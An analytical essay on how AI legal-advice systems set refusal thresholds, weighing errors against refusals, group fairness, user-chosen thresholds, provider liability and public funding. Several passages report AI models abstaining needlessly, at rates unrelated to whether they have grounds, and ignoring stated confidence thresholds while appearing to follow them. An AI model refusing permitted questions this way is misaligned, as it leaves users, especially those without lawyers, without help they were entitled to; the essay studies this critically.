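Thresholds of 0.90 and 0.50 give the same total cost. They differ only on the 200 questions with a confidence of 0.70, where an answer and a refusal both cost $900 on average. A refusal costs $300 for someone with a lawyer and $1,500 for someone without one, so lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 saves people without lawyers $60,000 and costs people with lawyers the same amount.

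### An accuracy target or the lowest total loss

A single accuracy target is easy to understand, and an outsider can check it without knowing anything about the users. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses held-out questions to keep the average error rate below a limit such as 10 percent. The main objection, which the paper also raises, is that people with hard questions may still get far more errors than the limit allows. In the example, a threshold of 0.50 meets a 10 percent limit, but 60 of the 83 errors fall on the 200 questions at 0.70.

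Setting the target also involves a less visible choice between users. Under a 4 percent limit, the system would refuse nearly all of the questions at 0.70. A provider that advertised 4 percent instead of 10 would shift more than $50,000 of losses onto people without lawyers, while its customers would see only a better accuracy figure.

A rule that minimizes total loss at least counts the cost of refusals. Jurayj and colleagues applied this rule to tax returns by combining errors and refusals into one price. Hackney (2014), in *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory*, traces a similar idea in legal scholarship to a 1970 book by Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a judge. Calabresi thought accident law should minimize the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them, with justice as a constraint. A refusal is one way to avoid an accident,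 so its cost should be included in the total.

Adding up losses ignores who bears them. It treats a $300 loss as the same for everyone, although money matters less to people the more they have. Calabresi criticized other economists for making this assumption. Losses are also hard to measure because what people will pay for something depends on how rich they are, as Calabresi and Melamed (1972) point out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. A provider that estimated the cost of a refusal from what users would pay for an answer would conclude that refusing poor people costs little.

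Some lawyers weigh harms in this way and reach a much stricter policy. Daily Journal's *Who's liable when ChatGPT gives bad legal advice* suggests that regulation could stop AI from giving any legal advice to people who aren't lawyers, because the harm "seems greater than the access lost". In the example, however, refusing all 1,000 questions would cost users $900,000, almost twice as much as never refusing. Harm to courts and opponents could change that, but refusing even the easiest questions from a user without a lawyer makes sense only if each wrong answer costs other people more than $297,000. Nippon says one user's filings cost it about that much, but the average wrong answer surely costs far less.

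### Equal rates across groups

Sargeant and colleagues argue that loan applicants should not get worse service because a developer had little data on people like them. Researchers have tried to fix this problem within the software. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites algorithms by Yin and colleagues that balance abstentions across groups. It also cites a result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a system forced to answer everything can't always meet certain standards of fairness, so letting it abstain can make it fairer.

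Equal refusal rates and equal error rates are different goals. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal refusal rates at every threshold only if confidence scores are statistically independent of group membership. Even then, one group's answers may be less accurate than another's.

A provider can also equalize answer rates by serving one group worse. In the earlier example, the system answered 75 percent of group A's questions and 30 percent of group B's. Refusing another 360 of group A's questions would close the gap without helping anyone in group B.

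The rule doesn't help choose a single threshold for the 1,000 questions, because both halves ask equally hard questions and would have equal rates at any threshold, even 0.99. But it would forbid separate thresholds, the policy with the lowest total loss. Equalizing the losses would be even worse. If the system never refused, each group would lose $459 per person, more than either loses under separate thresholds.

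### Priority for people with the worst alternatives

Prioritarianism holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. On that view, 0.50 is better than 0.90 because it cuts the average loss of people without lawyers from $519 to $399. The legal experts whom Cheong and colleagues consulted came close to this view when they wanted replies to reflect a user's time, location, income and access to help. Calabresi and Melamed support it by observing that societies often want everyone to have a minimum of certain goods, such as education, whatever their wealth. Legal help before an eviction is a plausible addition to those goods.

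Setting separate thresholds for people with and without lawyers reduces the total loss to $279,000, which is lower than with a single threshold of 0.50 or 0.90. People without lawyers lose no more than they would at 0.50, and people with lawyers lose no more than they would at 0.90. To set separate thresholds, the system has to know who has a lawyer.

The system could ask, "If I can't answer this, is there someone who can before your deadline?" This is a better question than one about income, since a well-paid tenant may not know a lawyer and a low-income tenant may already have a legal aid appointment. Answering it also reveals less private information.

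The system would have to rely on the reply, but in the example nobody gains by lying. Someone who had a lawyer but claimed not to would get answers at 0.70, which cost $900 on average, instead of paying $300. People are more likely to answer wrongly by mistake. If one reply in ten were mistaken, the total would rise to $291,000, and separate thresholds would remain better until half the replies were mistaken.

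The most serious objection is that poorer users would get less reliable answers. Of the answers given to people without lawyers, 9.2 percent would be wrong, compared with 3.3 percent for everyone else. One of Cheong's experts wanted something closer to the reverse, with more detailed advice for sophisticated users such as corporate clients, who are less likely to misuse it.

The gap comes entirely from 100 questions at 0.70 that people with lawyers would take to their lawyers. The two groups get equally accurate replies on every other answered question. Of the 100 people without lawyers who get these extra answers, 70 get correct ones and save $1,500 each. The other 30 act on a mistake and each lose $1,500 more than if the system had refused. The group comes out $60,000 ahead, but that doesn't help the 30 who lose money, and the system should at least warn people before they act on these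 answers.

The argument also depends on a wrong answer costing everyone the same. If it costs a person without a lawyer more than $5,000, perhaps because nobody catches the mistake in time, refusing is better for them at 0.70 too. An eviction could easily cost that much. So giving priority to the worst off doesn't always mean lowering the threshold, and a provider that assumed it did could harm the people it meant to help.

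### Letting the user choose

A system can avoid asking about users' means by showing the uncertain answer with a specific warning: "I think this notice is invalid, but about three in ten answers like this are wrong." A tenant with a lawyer would call the lawyer, and a tenant without one might act on the answer. If both understood the warning, the losses would be the same as with separate thresholds. Demir takes a similar view of research tools and would not leave the choice to the vendor. Users know their own stakes and alternatives better than any provider.

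A stated threshold is useless, though, if the system doesn't follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. The prompt told them to abstain unless their chance of being right exceeded a stated level. Raising that level from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more. Instead, the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when the prompt also limited replies to an answer or "I abstain", and by 5.5 points when it didn't.

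At a stated threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20 to 91 percent. The model was mostly reacting to the wording, though a user who saw so many refusals might think it was following the threshold. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, so the largest models may follow such instructions better.

Moon also tried putting the threshold outside the model. Ordinary software compared a corrected confidence score with the chosen threshold, so raising the threshold could never produce more answers. But when Moon corrected the scores on one set of trivia questions and applied the correction to another, the method did worse at 0.75 than the "I abstain" line. A legal tool with an adjustable threshold would need its scores corrected on legal questions.

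Even a perfect user-set threshold ignores the costs to everyone else. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* attributes the Nippon dispute to the absence of a built-in refusal, and argues for a fixed line between legal information and legal practice that applies regardless of any disclaimer. That would protect opponents, but it would also deny the tenant an assessment of her notice. A narrower remedy is to include costs to others when setting the threshold. At the $2,000 per wrong answer used earlier, those costs raise the threshold for a user without a lawyer to 0.70. If they exceed $2,000, letting that user choose an answer at 0.70 does more harm than good.

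### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

Users currently bear most of the losses. Some of Cheong's experts complained that providers rely on disclaimers that users can't negotiate. Roberts predicted to Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's terms would mainly hurt people without lawyers, who would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice anyway. Jurayj and colleagues think an organization that deploys an automated tax adviser should be partly accountable for it.

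Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*, explain that Calabresi's aim was to give both the people who cause accidents and the people who suffer them a reason to behave sensibly, not to eliminate accidents. Calabresi and Melamed's general rule is therefore to put a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party will prevent the loss if prevention costs less than the harm, and otherwise pay for it. If nobody knows who that is, they would put the loss on whoever can most easily pay the right party to act. When an AI system abstains on a legal question, that is the provider, since it can sign a contract with a legal publisher or a law firm, while a tenant can't organize thousands of strangers to buy the provider a better database.

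In legal AI, the answer varies with the cause:

| What went wrong | Who can avoid it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant never mentioned Florida | Provider | Have the system ask every user for the state |
| The tenant gave the wrong date after the system asked | User | Check the court papers |
| The database lacks the deciding case | Provider | Buy access once for all users |
| A lawyer files a citation without reading it | Lawyer | Read the case |
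| Two appeals courts disagree | State | Settle the rule by statute or a higher court's ruling |

The provider is often suggested as the party that should bear the cost, because it can fix a problem once for everybody. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that designing against user error is often efficient because one change spares every user from having to be constantly careful. If a lawyer spends 200 hours building a deadline check that saves 10,000 tenants an hour each, the net saving is 9,800 hours. The essay doesn't extend this argument to deliberate misuse, which is easy for users to avoid but hard for designers to prevent.

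Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that courts applying Calabresi's test to AI will pick the wrong party. The doctor, driver or loan officer closest to the accident looks like the cheapest avoider but has no control over how the system works. Segal would put liability on whoever can best observe and manage risk across the whole system. For a legal chatbot, that is the provider, because it can track refusals across all users, not just the one a tenant sees.

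The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* reaches the opposite conclusion for professional users, arguing that a securities firm with its own compliance team is better placed than a model's developer to prevent violations. That reasoning fits a law firm reasonably well, but the tenant has no compliance team. A court could also divide the loss. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions.

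Calabresi and Melamed treat the distribution of wealth as a separate ground for deciding who should bear a loss. A society may decide that a tenant about to lose her home shouldn't bear it, even where she, as the user, is the cheapest avoider.

### Making providers pay for refusals too

A provider that is liable only for its errors has a reason to stop answering, as the earlier example showed. The original version of New York's S7263 would have pushed providers in this direction. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) mathematically models doctors using a medical AI tool that is less accurate for some patients. In the model, raising liability from a low level can also widen the gap between patient groups in how much the tool is used, even when the aim is to protect the disadvantaged group. The firm switches to a tool that is equally accurate for everyone only when liability is high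 enough.

Suppose the provider also had to pay *W* each time it declined a question it would have answered correctly. If *p* is the probability of a right answer and *L* is the cost of a wrong one, answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L* and declining costs *p* × *W*. The provider then answers when:

*p* ≥ *L*/(*L* + *W*)

If *L* is $3,000 and *W* is the user's actual loss, the threshold is 0.67 for people without lawyers and 0.91 for people with them. In the example, these thresholds produce the same answers as 0.50 and 0.90, and so the same total of $279,000.

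The provider's share of that would be about $207,000, or $207 per question. A provider could not absorb this and keep its chatbot free. It would have to charge users, and people who can't afford $300 for a lawyer may not be able to afford $207 for a chatbot either. Still, one argument for this arrangement is that many people would each pay a little so that nobody loses $3,000. Hackney describes this as *loss spreading*, one of the main arguments for holding manufacturers liable without proof of fault.

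A tenant who is refused an answer would struggle to prove the refusal was wrongful, because she can't show what the system would have told her. A regulator could estimate the number of wrongful refusals by rerunning a random sample of declined questions with refusals switched off and having lawyers grade the answers. It could then charge the provider based on that estimate. Legislators would have to create this power, since tort law rarely requires anyone to answer a question.

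*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares policies for harms caused by AI agents. One milder option is to give companies immunity from some lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose how their systems work. A state could offer this immunity to companies that make legal chatbots, on the condition that they publish their chatbots' false abstentions.

### Public money for declined questions

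Under every policy so far, half the users have nowhere to go after a refusal. A state could change that by paying the $300 lawyer's fee for people who can't. The total loss, including these fees, would then be lowest with a threshold of 0.90 for everyone. For the 1,000 questions, the public would pay $45,000, and the total loss would fall from $279,000 under separate thresholds to $159,000. People without lawyers would lose $69 each on average instead of $399. They would also get answers as reliable as everyone else's.

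This beats every threshold in the table, but only if the lawyers have time, which legal aid offices already lack. People would also gain by claiming they can't pay, which they wouldn't under separate thresholds.

The provider might also abuse the arrangement by refusing freely, since the public would pay for it. At a threshold of 0.99, the public's cost would double to $90,000. Charging the provider $300 for every question it declines would discourage this, but only alongside liability for errors. With that charge in place, a provider that paid $100 per error would never refuse, while one that paid $3,000 would choose a threshold of 0.90, which keeps the total loss lowest.

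Haykel also discusses no-fault funds, which compensate victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A fund for declined questions would work similarly, except that it would pay for help before the harm happened.

### What a refusal policy should report

Each rule requires information that providers rarely publish:

| Rule | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|
| One accuracy target | Error rates, including on the hardest questions |
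| Lowest total loss | The cost of each kind of error and refusal |
| Equal rates across groups | Errors, refusals and false abstentions by group |
| Priority for the worst alternatives | What people in each group do after a refusal, and what it costs them |
| Threshold chosen by the user | Whether the system follows the setting, and what errors cost other people |
| Losses placed on the provider | Errors and false abstentions, with the loss from each |

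A refusal rate alone reveals little about whether a system's refusals are justified. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was on the list, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36 to 49 percent of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63 percent of the time. Removing the right answer raised every model's abstention rate, but the increases were small compared with the differences between models, and the evidence for an increase was firm for only two. Most of the variation therefore reflected how readily each model abstains, whether or not it has a reason to.

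Demir wants evaluations to report two error rates separately, one for citing a source when none of the available sources fits and one for abstaining needlessly. Moon would also have them report whether decisions respond to the stated threshold and which questions the system answers. A legal provider should also sort errors by severity, because an error rate gives equal weight to a reply that omits the rent deposit and one that gets a form's name wrong.

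What happens after a refusal is the hardest thing to measure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that earlier studies of how users respond to abstention didn't examine whether users then accept the advice they do get, or whether this varies between people. If refusals make some users distrust later answers, the cost of a refusal is higher than any of the figures here. A provider could contact a random sample of the people it turned away and ask whether they found help, what they did and how the case ended. The sample would have to include people who never replied to a referral, since those who gave up are the easiest to miss.
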